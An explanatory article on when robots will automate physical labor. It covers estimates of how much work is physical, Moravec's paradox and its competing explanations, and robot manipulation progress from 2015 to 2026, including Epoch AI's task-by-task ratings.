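# When robots will automate physical labor: forecasts, evidence and what they mean for AI timelines

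## What counts as automating physical labor, and how much work is physical?

Physical labor is work that needs a body on the spot, such as lifting, assembling, cleaning, driving or caring for someone. Cognitive labor takes in and produces information, so a person could in principle do it remotely through a computer. Machines have been taking over parts of both for a long time, but recent advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly been in cognitive work. Robots that can do a range of ordinary physical jobs have developed more slowly. In *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Matthew Barnett drew the common inference that machines may automate a large share of knowledge work before they take over physical jobs. How far behind physical jobs will be depends partly on the technology and partly on what "automate"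 means.

### From a demonstration to everyday use

Folding laundry at home is a good test case because nearly everyone has done it and few people think of it as difficult. Commercial laundries pay people to do similar work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024), 88.9% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers need only light strength (lifting up to 25 pounds), and 89.8% need more than a few hours but no more than a month of preparation. About 64.5% (the margin of error is wide) do fine work with their fingers for between 2% and a third of the day. A person can therefore learn the job in weeks, but a machine has to get through five stages before it has replaced that person.

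Automating a physical task starts with a demonstration, such as a robot folding a towel on camera at least once. The engineers may have chosen the towel, the table and the lighting, and they may have published the best of forty attempts. The video still shows that the robot's arms and hands are physically capable of the task and that some sequence of movements completes it.

Reliable performance with transfer comes next. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed without human help. Engineers often count it in "nines": 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were absent from the robot's training. A household robot needs transfer because laundry includes fitted sheets and inside-out socks as well as towels, and bedrooms differ. It needs reliability because small error rates add up over many pieces. If a load has fifty pieces, a robot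 that succeeds with 99% of pieces gets through the whole load without a mistake about 60% of the time. At 99.9% it does so about 95% of the time, and at 90% almost never.

Then the robot has to cost less than the worker. Cost parity is the point at which an hour's worth of human output costs the same from a robot as from a person. A robot that folds laundry at a third of human speed therefore has to cost a third as much per hour to reach parity. Its cost includes the purchase price, repairs, electricity and any human help. The comparison is odd in a home, where the person folding is usually unpaid, so the robot's cost has to be weighed against the value of their free time.

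After that, manufacturers have to build enough of them. A machine that meets every test above may exist only as a few dozen prototypes. A factory making 100,000 a year would take 1,000 years to supply 100 million homes with one robot each.

The last stage is adoption. People have to want a robot, trust it around small children and find room for it, and regulators and insurers may want a say. The stages can overlap. Making more robots usually lowers their cost, and some rich households will buy one long before it reaches cost parity.

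A person who says "robots will fold our laundry by 2030" could mean any of these, and forecasts often don't specify which. One lab video would be enough for the weakest meaning, but the strongest requires robots in most homes, which could come decades later. Within two sentences of his essay, Barnett writes that robots capable of fully cleaning a suburban house "still appear years away", which concerns what a robot can do, and that AI may overtake physical jobs only after knowledge work, which concerns who holds the jobs.

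Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of US work hours, 44% through software agents and 13% through robots. The estimate includes technologies that engineers have shown only in a laboratory, so it is closer to a measure of what has been demonstrated than a forecast of unemployment. Adoption could take decades, according to the report, which notes that electricity took more than 30 years to spread. It puts the price of advanced humanoids (robots of roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs) at $150,000 to $500,000 each in the United States, and the price needed for large-scale adoption at $20,000 to $50,000.

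### How a robot works

Nearly every robot has sensors, actuators, joints, some kind of hand and a control program. The sensors include cameras, which record the scene, and encoders in the joints, which measure their angles. Some robots also have force or touch sensors in the wrist or fingertips. The actuators move the joints, and in most arms they are geared electric motors, one per joint.

A degree of freedom is one independent way a machine can move. An elbow has one, since it only bends and straightens. An arm needs six to reach any point within its range at any angle, three for position and three for orientation, so six joints are standard on factory arms. The gripper at the end of the arm is often just two flat fingers that open and close, or a suction cup. A human hand has more than twenty degrees of freedom, and robot hands that come near that number tend to be expensive and fragile.

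Manipulation means changing the position or state of objects by contact, such as dragging a towel across a table. Dexterity is manipulation that requires precise control of fingers, force and touch, such as finding a towel's edge in a heap and pinching one layer of cloth instead of two.

The policy is the program that turns sensor measurements into movement. Many times a second, it takes in the latest images and joint angles and computes where each joint should go next. If a corner of the towel slips, the next image shows the slip, and a good policy changes the movement. Engineers used to write policies by hand, but now they more often train a neural network on examples. A robot foundation model is a network that developers pretrain on broad data from many tasks or many robots, then adapt to particular jobs. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot foundation model that maps camera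 images and a written instruction ("fold the towel in thirds") to movements.

Viewers of a video of a robot folding laundry often cannot tell whether the robot is scripted, teleoperated or autonomous. A scripted robot replays movements that a programmer specified in advance, sometimes using a camera to correct for a part that is slightly out of place. A teleoperated robot is controlled by a person at a distance, either to get the work done or to record training data. An autonomous robot runs on its policy, without a person steering. If the robot in the video is teleoperated, the folding has not been automated, because a worker still spends the time on it.

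Most industrial robots in use are scripted. For much of the past century, Yee and colleagues write, machines did little more than what people had programmed them to do. This works very well in a factory, because engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit the script so that, for example, the same door panel arrives at the same spot and angle every minute. Replaying a fixed movement is fast and, once tested, predictable. Learned policies do badly by that standard. On a line that handles one part a minute, a policy with 99% reliability would fail about five times in an eight-hour shift, and each failure could stop the line.

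A script covers only one task in one arrangement. Somebody has to program it and build the fixtures that hold the parts, an expense that pays off over a million door panels but would never pay off over one family's washing, which lands in a different heap every time. Automating physical work outside factories therefore mostly depends on general-purpose robots, which can do many different tasks in places nobody has arranged for them, without a new program for each. Yee and colleagues judge that most physical work still demands fine motor skill, dexterity and awareness of the situation that technology cannot yet reproduce reliably.

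### How much work is physical?

The best-known estimates measure physical work indirectly, by counting the work that people could do from home. The rest is tied to a place.

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, made the most influential count during the first COVID-19 lockdowns. They used O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that includes surveys of what each occupation involves. They ruled out doing an occupation at home if it met any of 15 conditions. Some conditions are plainly physical, such as handling and moving objects being very important to the job, or the average respondent spending most of the time walking or running. Others are indirect, such as using email less than once a month or dealing with violent people at least weekly. After weighting the remaining occupations by employment, they found that 37% of US jobs could be done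 entirely at home. Those jobs carried 46% of wages, assuming equal hours, which implies that the other jobs pay about 30% less on average, so a robot would have to cost less to undercut the workers who do them.

The estimate that 37% of jobs can be done at home is an upper bound, because the method excludes only jobs that clearly cannot be and ignores much else that would make working from home awkward. It counts 98% of the 8.8 million US teachers as able to work from home, and reclassifying them would lower the total by about six percentage points. In the appendix, it also classifies childcare workers and couriers as able to work from home, but not travel agents and telephone operators. When the two economists instead rated every occupation by their own judgment, they got 32% of jobs and 42% of wages, so these odd results partly cancel out. The two methods hardly differ for the most physical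 occupations. The share of jobs that could be done at home is zero for construction, cooking and building cleaning, and 1% or less for factory production.

Barnett's count for Epoch AI used the same database but classified individual tasks instead of whole occupations. He had GPT-4o label every task as remote or in-person based on its description, and he checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled 34% of tasks as remote.

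The similarity between the 37% and 34% figures is mostly a coincidence, since the first is a share of jobs and the second a share of tasks. When Barnett grouped his task labels by occupation, only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18% had all of the top three. He attributes the gap between these figures and the 37% to a difference in purpose. The 37% estimate counted teaching as possible at home because video lessons were good enough in a pandemic. Barnett wanted to know which tasks an AI agent with control of a computer might soon take over, and the looser standards of a lockdown are a poor guide to that. The 37% is also a share of workers, while the 13% is a share of occupations, in which a tiny profession can count as much as a huge one.

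The task count is the better guide to automation, which tends to take over jobs one task at a time. It also shows that most jobs mix remote and in-person tasks. If remote tasks were scattered at random, fewer than 1% of occupations would have five out of five. The actual share is 13%, so remote tasks are concentrated in certain professions. Still, most occupations have at least one main task that someone must do in person. The labels are the weak point, because they come from one model's reading of short descriptions and were only lightly checked.

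Neither count measures physical effort, because some tasks, such as greeting visitors at a reception desk, require a person to be present but involve little physical work. Yee and colleagues tried to measure physical work directly and estimated that it takes up about 35% of US work hours. Physical tasks fill more than half of the working day for about 40% of US workers, including drivers, cooks, construction workers and healthcare aides. Barnett's method leaves 66% of tasks as in-person. The gap between the two figures consists largely of work that requires presence more than physical effort, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts hours and the other counts tasks.

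Little physical work is heavy. In 2025, 30.3% of US workers had sedentary jobs and only 6.9% had jobs that required heavy or very heavy strength, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*. The rest had jobs that required light or medium strength. The survey also found that telework was available to 14.7% of workers, well under half the share Dingel and Neiman thought feasible.

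Poorer countries have more physical work. Researchers at the International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency, asked labor-market experts to estimate who could work from home in each occupation in their own countries. *Working from home* (VoxEU, 2020) reports that about 18% of the world's workers could, with around 30% in North America and Western Europe and 6% in sub-Saharan Africa. A World Bank working paper by Garrote Sanchez, Gomez Parra and colleagues estimated that one job in five worldwide could be done from home, and one in 26 in low-income countries.

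These figures measure physical labor less cleanly than the American ones. The World Bank's count of jobs that can be done from home requires internet access, so it excludes an accountant without a connection. According to the World Bank's *Who on Earth Can Work from Home* (2020), ignoring internet access would raise the count by around 27% on average, which would bring the global share to roughly one in four. The labor agency's category of working from home errs in the opposite direction, because it includes people who do physical labor at home, such as rolling cigarettes or stitching embroidery.

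UN News (2026) reports a projected 186 million people out of work this year, at an unemployment rate of 4.9%, which implies about 3.6 billion in work. If 75% to 82% of them have jobs tied to a place, that is 2.7 to 3 billion people. A stricter count, of people who spend most of their hours on physical tasks, is rougher. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, counted 916 million people working in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2023, or 26.1% of world employment, and nearly all of them do physical work. Applying the American share of 40% to everyone else adds about 1.1 billion, for a total near 2 billion. That is probably too low, since jobs outside farming are also more physical in poor countries than in the United States. Street vendors, for example, are six times as common in low-income countries as in high-income ones.

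## Why has physical skill been harder for machines than abstract reasoning?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as seeing and grasping, have been hard for computers, while much abstract reasoning has been easy. It is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that programmers could fairly easily get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

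Moravec was generalizing from the history of his field. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalled that by 1965 computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their machines. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top 100, though people had to type in the moves. The best machine for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

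Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had learned the same thing at MIT. In the late 1960s he and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to build a robot that could stack children's blocks, and they needed hundreds of small programs to do it. Some only checked that the robot's planned actions had really happened. They even had to stop the robot from pulling a block out of the tower it was building to put on top. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky concluded that many everyday problems are more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard. He thought people overlook this because "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

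Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, responded in the 1980s by building robots that sensed and acted but had no reasoning component. He later complained that early AI researchers had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess, and had ignored what a four-year-old can do easily, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair.

### The evolutionary explanation

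Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, natural selection has had far longer to improve perception and movement, which makes them effortless for people and hard for engineers to reproduce, while reasoning only seems difficult because people are not very good at it.

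He also estimated the size of the gap by comparing the human retina with computer vision programs that do similar processing. He calculated that matching a retina takes a billion computations per second, and matching a whole brain about ten trillion. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception and movement.

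Age cannot be the full explanation, though. In his 2024 Epoch AI essay *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil pointed out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil based his version of the argument on estimates of how much the brain computes. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If one firing is worth roughly one arithmetic operation, the brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, about as many as a single Nvidia H100, a data center chip.

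Storing one byte for each synapse in the brain would take 100 terabytes. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times less, so it cannot specify the strength of each connection. Evolution must instead have shaped the brain's general layout, the way it learns, and some instincts, leaving each person to learn the rest. If the brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, growing up over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, takes 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

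Epoch AI attributes differences in performance between AI systems to compute, data and algorithms, and Erdil used the same three factors to compare people with AI. Leading AI models already use at least as much compute as a brain and learn from far more data, so if people are still better at something, the brain must have better algorithms for it. Evolution would have found very good algorithms only for skills that are old and made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Reasoning is too recent, and communication, though old, brought little advantage to an animal whose companions communicated badly.

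Erdil then explained why this result seems paradoxical. When evolution has selected strongly for a skill over a long time, nearly everyone ends up at a similar level, but people judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the rest. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbor's. Chess therefore looks harder than language, and language harder than controlling one's muscles, though Erdil believes the true order is the reverse. As a rough forecasting rule, AI should automate a task sooner if there is a larger gap between the median person and the best people after the same amount of training.

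By this rule, the tasks automated early include the abstract parts of mathematics and science (AI research among them), software engineering, writing novels, composing music, and much of the work of senior managers, though Erdil expected managers to keep their positions for social and legal reasons. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come late. Dexterity matters more than working in person, so teachers and pharmacists, who work mostly in person but need little dexterity, are not in the late group.

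The first part of the forecast has held up. By December 2025, according to Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not write down the answers with a pencil. But Erdil made the forecast at the end of 2024, when chatbots already wrote fluent English and usable code, so part of it was easy to predict. He called the picture speculative himself, and it assumes that a much better design for seeing and moving existed for evolution to find.

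Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, extended the argument to the whole US economy. He had language models rate about 19,000 work tasks on how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much the task relies on know-how that people cannot put into words, and how far the brain's algorithms are ahead of machines'. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. These scores show what the theory implies for each job but do not test it, because the theory determined what the models rated. They agree fairly well (correlation 0.72) with an earlier index of exposure to language models, but that index also relied partly on ratings by a language model.

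### Scarce data and costly mistakes

Physical Intelligence, which develops robot foundation models, attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. The web is full of proofs and code, but almost nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and no one could explain it. If this is the main cause, a physical skill should become learnable once someone has recorded enough examples of it, however long ago it evolved.

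Physical Intelligence has some evidence of its own. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of chores to challenge humanoid robots, including using a key, spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out. The company's engineers adapted their existing robot foundation model to these chores, with under nine hours of recorded data for most of them, and the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. When the engineers adapted an ordinary vision-language model, trained on images and text but not on robot data, in the same way, it succeeded at none of the chores.

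Physical Intelligence was testing its own product, but an outsider, Holson, chose the chores, and the comparison isolates the effect of broad robot data fairly well. Holson had expected that it would be a year or more before robots could do the hardest chores. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had also assumed some of them would require a sense of force. The company's robots had only cameras, and seem to have judged force from how the objects bent and squashed.

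Robots remain very unreliable even at tasks they have learned, which scarce data does not explain. Part of the reason may be that physical mistakes are harder to undo. A robot that drops a glass cannot reverse the mistake the way a writer can delete a wrong word. Mistakes in movement also build on each other. When a robot that learned by copying people drifts slightly off the path they showed it, its cameras record a scene that was not in its training, so its next movement is a little worse and it drifts further.

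*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this. With simple policies, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look easy to control. If a policy instead chooses from a fixed set of symbols, as a language model does, the error grows at most polynomially. An error that grows by 10% a step is about 190 million times as large after 200 steps, which may be a few seconds of movement for a robot, while one that grows with the square of the number of steps is 40,000 times as large. In practice, a robot would fail long before its error grew by either amount.

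Errors don't grow exponentially in every robot that learns by copying. More sophisticated policies can reduce the growth, and demonstrations that cover enough variation can prevent it. But the paper proves that when the system being controlled is unstable, no method can avoid exponential growth by copying alone, without practice. If the main obstacle is that mistakes have serious consequences, robots should learn fastest where they can practice and fail without them.

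### Does the pattern exist?

These explanations all assume that the pattern is real. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody had tested whether it is. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. He thinks researchers have instead looked at the tasks they find interesting. Few people discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

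Leaving out the tasks that are easy for both people and AI, or hard for both, can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people, and 25 are easy only for AI. The correlation between human and AI difficulty is zero, but it becomes −1 if researchers ignore the 50 tasks on which people and AI agree. The earlier essay *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic* similarly argued that human and computer difficulty are "just not particularly aligned at all". Test designers reinforce the impression that they are opposed. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), AI's strong results on human intelligence tests led researchers to write new tests specifically around things that are easy for people but not for AI.

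Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary account. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it builds on everything animal brains learned before it, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a computer to master. He argues that the programs Moravec had in mind work only in closed settings with complete rules, such as chess. The list of supposedly hard skills has also changed. People cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until deep learning rapidly improved object recognition around 2012. The summary of *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, an Epoch AI podcast with Erdil, applies the paradox to agency and common sense. If the list of hard skills can change after the fact, the paradox is not much use for forecasting.

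In partial tests published in 2026, people and AI mostly struggled with the same things. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* compared how hard individual puzzles were for people and for three AI models. The average correlations were 0.59, 0.62 and 0.72, about as high as those between the models themselves, though the estimates are very uncertain for some puzzle types. In *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of long computer tasks, AI agents did badly on 76.3% of the tasks that people predicted would be hard and on 44.4% of those they predicted would be easy. *CogToM*, which tests understanding of other people's minds, also found broad agreement, except on a cluster of tasks where two human experts always gave the same answer and models scored below 30%.

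These results count against the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for AI and vice versa. Erdil instead expects the difficulty of tasks for people and for AI to be related, because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, but he regards perception and movement as the large exception. None of the three tests involved a robot, so they cannot show whether he is right about that exception. There is a hint in the computer benchmark that he may be, because agents still struggled with short, routine tasks when they had to react to the screen with precise timing, and robots constantly need precise timing.

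Narayanan's argument about selection is also weaker against the narrower claim that matters here. Many tasks are easy or hard for both people and AI, but a computer could still beat nearly everyone at chess decades before a robot could fold a shirt. Erdil argues in Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the usual alternative for making predictions, extrapolating from what AI can do today, has done badly. In 2013 Frey and Osborne predicted that computerization would depend on programmers' ability to plan for every contingency, which later developments proved wrong. A newer extrapolation also failed, most notably because of generative AI.

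### Walking, driving and assembly

The order in which robots' physical skills have improved helps distinguish between the explanations. If evolution alone explained the difficulty, walking should be among the last skills robots master, because natural selection has refined animal movement for hundreds of millions of years and precise finger work for far less time. Yet *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes "tremendous progress in recent years" in getting legged robots over rough ground, while fine work with the hands, such as assembling small parts, remains difficult.

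Simulation is probably the main reason. Engineers can train a walking policy on thousands of virtual robots, which can fall over millions of times without damage. The physics of a rigid leg hitting the ground is also simple enough that the policy often works on a real machine. Cloth, cables and greasy pans are much harder to simulate accurately. This fits the explanations based on data and on the consequences of mistakes. It is also compatible with Erdil's theory, because he expects automation to come early where AI can train on much more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. But in that case, the prediction depends mostly on the availability of data and little on the age of the skill.

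Driving and warehouse navigation also came before dexterous assembly. A car has few controls and has to avoid touching anything except the road, whereas a robot hand has to touch things precisely. Warehouse navigation is easier still, because the robots move slowly over floors that engineers have laid out for them and can simply stop when uncertain, which can be fatal on a highway. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, was testing cars on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024. Cars could drive themselves in demonstrations for most of those 15 years, and he thinks the delay came from making them reliable.

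### A delay of unknown length

Moravec expected the gap to close. He noted that computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, which would close a millionfold deficit in forty years, or by about 2031. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have enough processing power in the 2020s. He expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, able to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals using a billion operations per second. The next generation would learn from experience, and in the 2020s robots would practice tasks in simulation before doing them.

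Computing power grew roughly on the schedule Moravec predicted. An ordinary phone now far exceeds a billion operations per second, and if Erdil's figures are right, one data center chip matches the raw processing power of a brain. But robots that can clean any bathroom and cook any meal did not follow, so processing power was not the only obstacle. Moravec was more accurate about simulation, which engineers now use much as he described.

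None of the explanations implies that the gap is permanent. Recordings accumulate, simulators improve and policies become better at recovering from mistakes. Even in Erdil's theory, more data can make up for worse algorithms. The theories don't predict how long this will take, and Narayanan warns against taking comfort from the paradox, because robotics could have a sudden breakthrough just as computer vision did. Holson used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away, but he lowered his estimate to at least six after seeing robots do his chores. He remains cautious because a robot that can handle one sock on one table may fail with a different sock under different lighting, and each step toward handling more variety seems to take about ten times as much data.

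## How far has robot manipulation come since 2015?

In June 2015, 23 teams brought robots to Pomona, California, for the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest that the US military's research agency started after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Each robot had an hour to complete eight disaster-response tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and cutting a hole in a wall. Three robots finished all eight, the fastest in just under 45 minutes, and many others fell over. People controlled the robots remotely for much of the course, so the contest tested machinery and teleoperation more than autonomy.

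A month earlier, Amazon had tested autonomous robots on a much narrower job. In the first Amazon Picking Challenge, each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 particular products off a warehouse shelf. The teams knew in advance which 25 products might appear. The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked 10 of the 12, or one every two minutes.

Over the next few years, Google's researchers had robots learn to grasp through practice instead of following hand-written rules. In 2016 they reported more than 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins, using up to 14 robot arms. By 2018 they had a policy, trained on 580,000 practice grasps, that picked up unfamiliar objects in 96% of attempts. The robot could pick any object in the bin, though, and did not have to do anything with it afterward.

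In 2019 OpenAI got a humanlike robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network only had to turn them without dropping the cube. The network had practiced entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution took 15 turns and in 20% when it took 26.

Each of these systems had one skill, but Google's RT-1 (2022) learned to follow more than 700 instructions, such as putting a can in a drawer. It learned from 130,000 demonstrations that people had recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. Before RT-1, engineers usually designed and tuned separate programs for detecting objects and planning movements, according to a profile of Physical Intelligence in the newsletter *Startups to Join*. RT-1 instead predicted the robot's next movement, much as a language model predicts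 the next word. It succeeded in 97% of attempts at instructions it had trained on and 76% of attempts at new ones.

Google's researchers built RT-2 (2023) on a model already trained on images and text from the web, and it was the first system they called a vision-language-action model. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1. In 2024, Physical Intelligence released π0 (pi-zero), which could control several kinds of robot. Users could give it a written instruction or fine-tune it for a difficult job.

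### How a vision-language-action model works

Engineers start with an ordinary vision-language model and pretrain it on recordings of many types of robot doing many tasks. Usually a person teleoperates the robot while a computer saves the camera images, the joint angles and the person's commands many times a second. The model receives the images, the angles and a written instruction, and learns to predict the commands that came next.

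A network built to produce words needs some way to produce movements. RT-2 divides each direction of movement into 256 steps and outputs the step numbers as text. π0 has a separate component, the action expert, which gradually turns random numbers into a smooth series of movements over several passes, a technique called flow matching. Training this component can damage what the rest of the network has learned from the web, and *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on the company's models, describes a later method that prevents this.

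Then engineers fine-tune the model on one task. In the usual method, which Holson described in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, people puppeteer a robot through the same 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, and a network learns to mimic them. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

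Pretraining seems to help. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison that covered 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A fine-tuned pretrained model did at least as well as models trained for a single task on nearly all the tasks.

The policy produces movement in chunks, typically about a second long. Large networks take time to compute, so a robot that waited for each new chunk would keep stopping. Physical Intelligence therefore has the network compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper by the group Grid Robotics, this method works with delays of more than 300 milliseconds. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, instead uses networks that run at different speeds. In its Helix 02 system, one network controls the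 whole body 1,000 times a second, and another turns images into movements 200 times a second.

A policy trained only to copy people works at their pace and is prone to drift. In November 2025, Amin and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence described a way to add practice to this training. The robot attempts the task, a person takes over by teleoperation when it goes wrong, and the policy trains on both the attempts and the corrections. The method labels actions by whether they made success more likely, and at run time engineers prompt the policy for the better kind. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

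### The models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the progress since π0 has been in handling unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025, trained on data from about 104 homes. It could tidy bedrooms and clean kitchens in homes it hadn't been trained on, though it often failed on the first try. The blog Live in the Future reports that π0.7, from 2026, matched the company's own specialist models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes. If that holds up, a general model can now do a job as well as one fine-tuned for it.

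In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics system, one model interprets the instruction and passes the next step to a second model, which moves the robot. Robots running version 1.5 plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer and then unplugged them. Figure's Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes.

Two startups claim to have greatly reduced the amount of data a robot needs to learn a new task. In August 2026 Generalist announced that its latest model could do a new task after a single human demonstration, and Skild AI soon made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes. That March, roboticists at a trade fair had told Understanding AI that the most impressive demo they saw was Generalist's, in which two arms put a phone into its box and took it out. They were impressed mainly because the company had prepared the demo in a few days without training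 the robot in the exhibition hall, whereas in earlier years a change of lighting could ruin a demo.

The strongest figure for reliability in new settings comes from Sunday, a startup that makes a home robot called Memo. Sunday reports that Memo folded laundry with 99.1% success in homes it had never seen, with no retraining for each home. According to the trade site humanoid.guide, Memo succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts across nine types of garment, and the median fold took 2 minutes 13 seconds. The true success rate in those conditions is probably between 98.2% and 99.6%. At 99.1%, a robot would fold a fifty-piece load without a mistake about 64% of the time, and the load would take nearly two hours.

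Sunday ran the test itself and chose the homes, the garments and the definition of success. Most results in the field have the same problem, including Dyna Robotics' claim that its Dyna-2 model met customers' acceptance criteria 87% of the time at sites not in its training data. The two numbers don't show which company has the better robot.

### Epoch AI's assessment

Rivière and Denain tried to get around this by rating tasks instead of companies. They defined 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation and looked for the best robot of any shape at each one, excluding scripted and teleoperated robots. Their scale has five levels. At the "early research stage," robots have shown only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab," they have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints. At "validated in lab," they have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable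 in controlled settings. "Pilot deployment" is real use in a limited area or for limited work, and "production deployment" is commercial use that pays for itself and meets the industry's safety and quality standards.

These are their ratings for the 11 manipulation tasks in February 2026:

| Task | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing varied items | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan arm stows rigid and fragile goods at close to human speed |
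| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A Figure humanoid reached about 95% accuracy in an uncut hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but 75% of harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence's robots put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes |
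| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots have plugged in cables only where the ports are easy to reach |
| Inserting small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Robots have turned a key, put earphones in their case and laced shoes |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots have loaded dishwashers, wiped counters and washed a pan, but none has done the whole job |
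| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | A Unitree humanoid spilled water on the floor and poured some on the leaves |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Robots have carried bags to a bin, but none has closed the bag |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A Berkeley robot held planks in place while a person did all the screwing |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Robots have grilled meat and made a sandwich, but not pasta or a salad |

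The three navigation tasks, which demand less precision, did better. Underwater inspection is in production, and food delivery and carrying people around large buildings are in pilot deployment. Warehouse picking, where the best robot in 2015 picked ten items in 20 minutes, is the only manipulation task in production. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that its reliability is above 99% and possibly 99.9%. Warehouse operators can design the building around the robot, and the task is always to pick something up and put it somewhere else.

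Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people at these tasks. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and a household robot can work while its owner is out. Their argument is convincing for homes but less so for factories, where a robot working 20 hours a day matches an eight-hour worker only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower. At 3 to 10 times slower, it does between two and seven hours' worth of human work a day.

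In their view, the main bottleneck is transfer. Most demonstrations involve robots that engineers fine-tuned for one task in one setting. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, for example, it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. Transfer matters less in warehouses than in homes because an arm that can do only one kind of warehouse pick has an obvious buyer, while a robot that can use only one lock does not.

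Companies' own figures are worth checking even when the evidence looks good. Rivière and Denain consider Dyna's robots the best evidence of sustained laundry work, because one ran for 24 hours without human help and folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. They put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. But 850 napkins in 24 hours is about one every 100 seconds, so if that estimate is right, a person would need a full minute to fold each napkin. Either the fold was elaborate or the robot was much slower than they estimate. Dyna's robots have also folded 200,000 towels for commercial customers, which is better evidence of usefulness, though towels are about the easiest laundry to fold.

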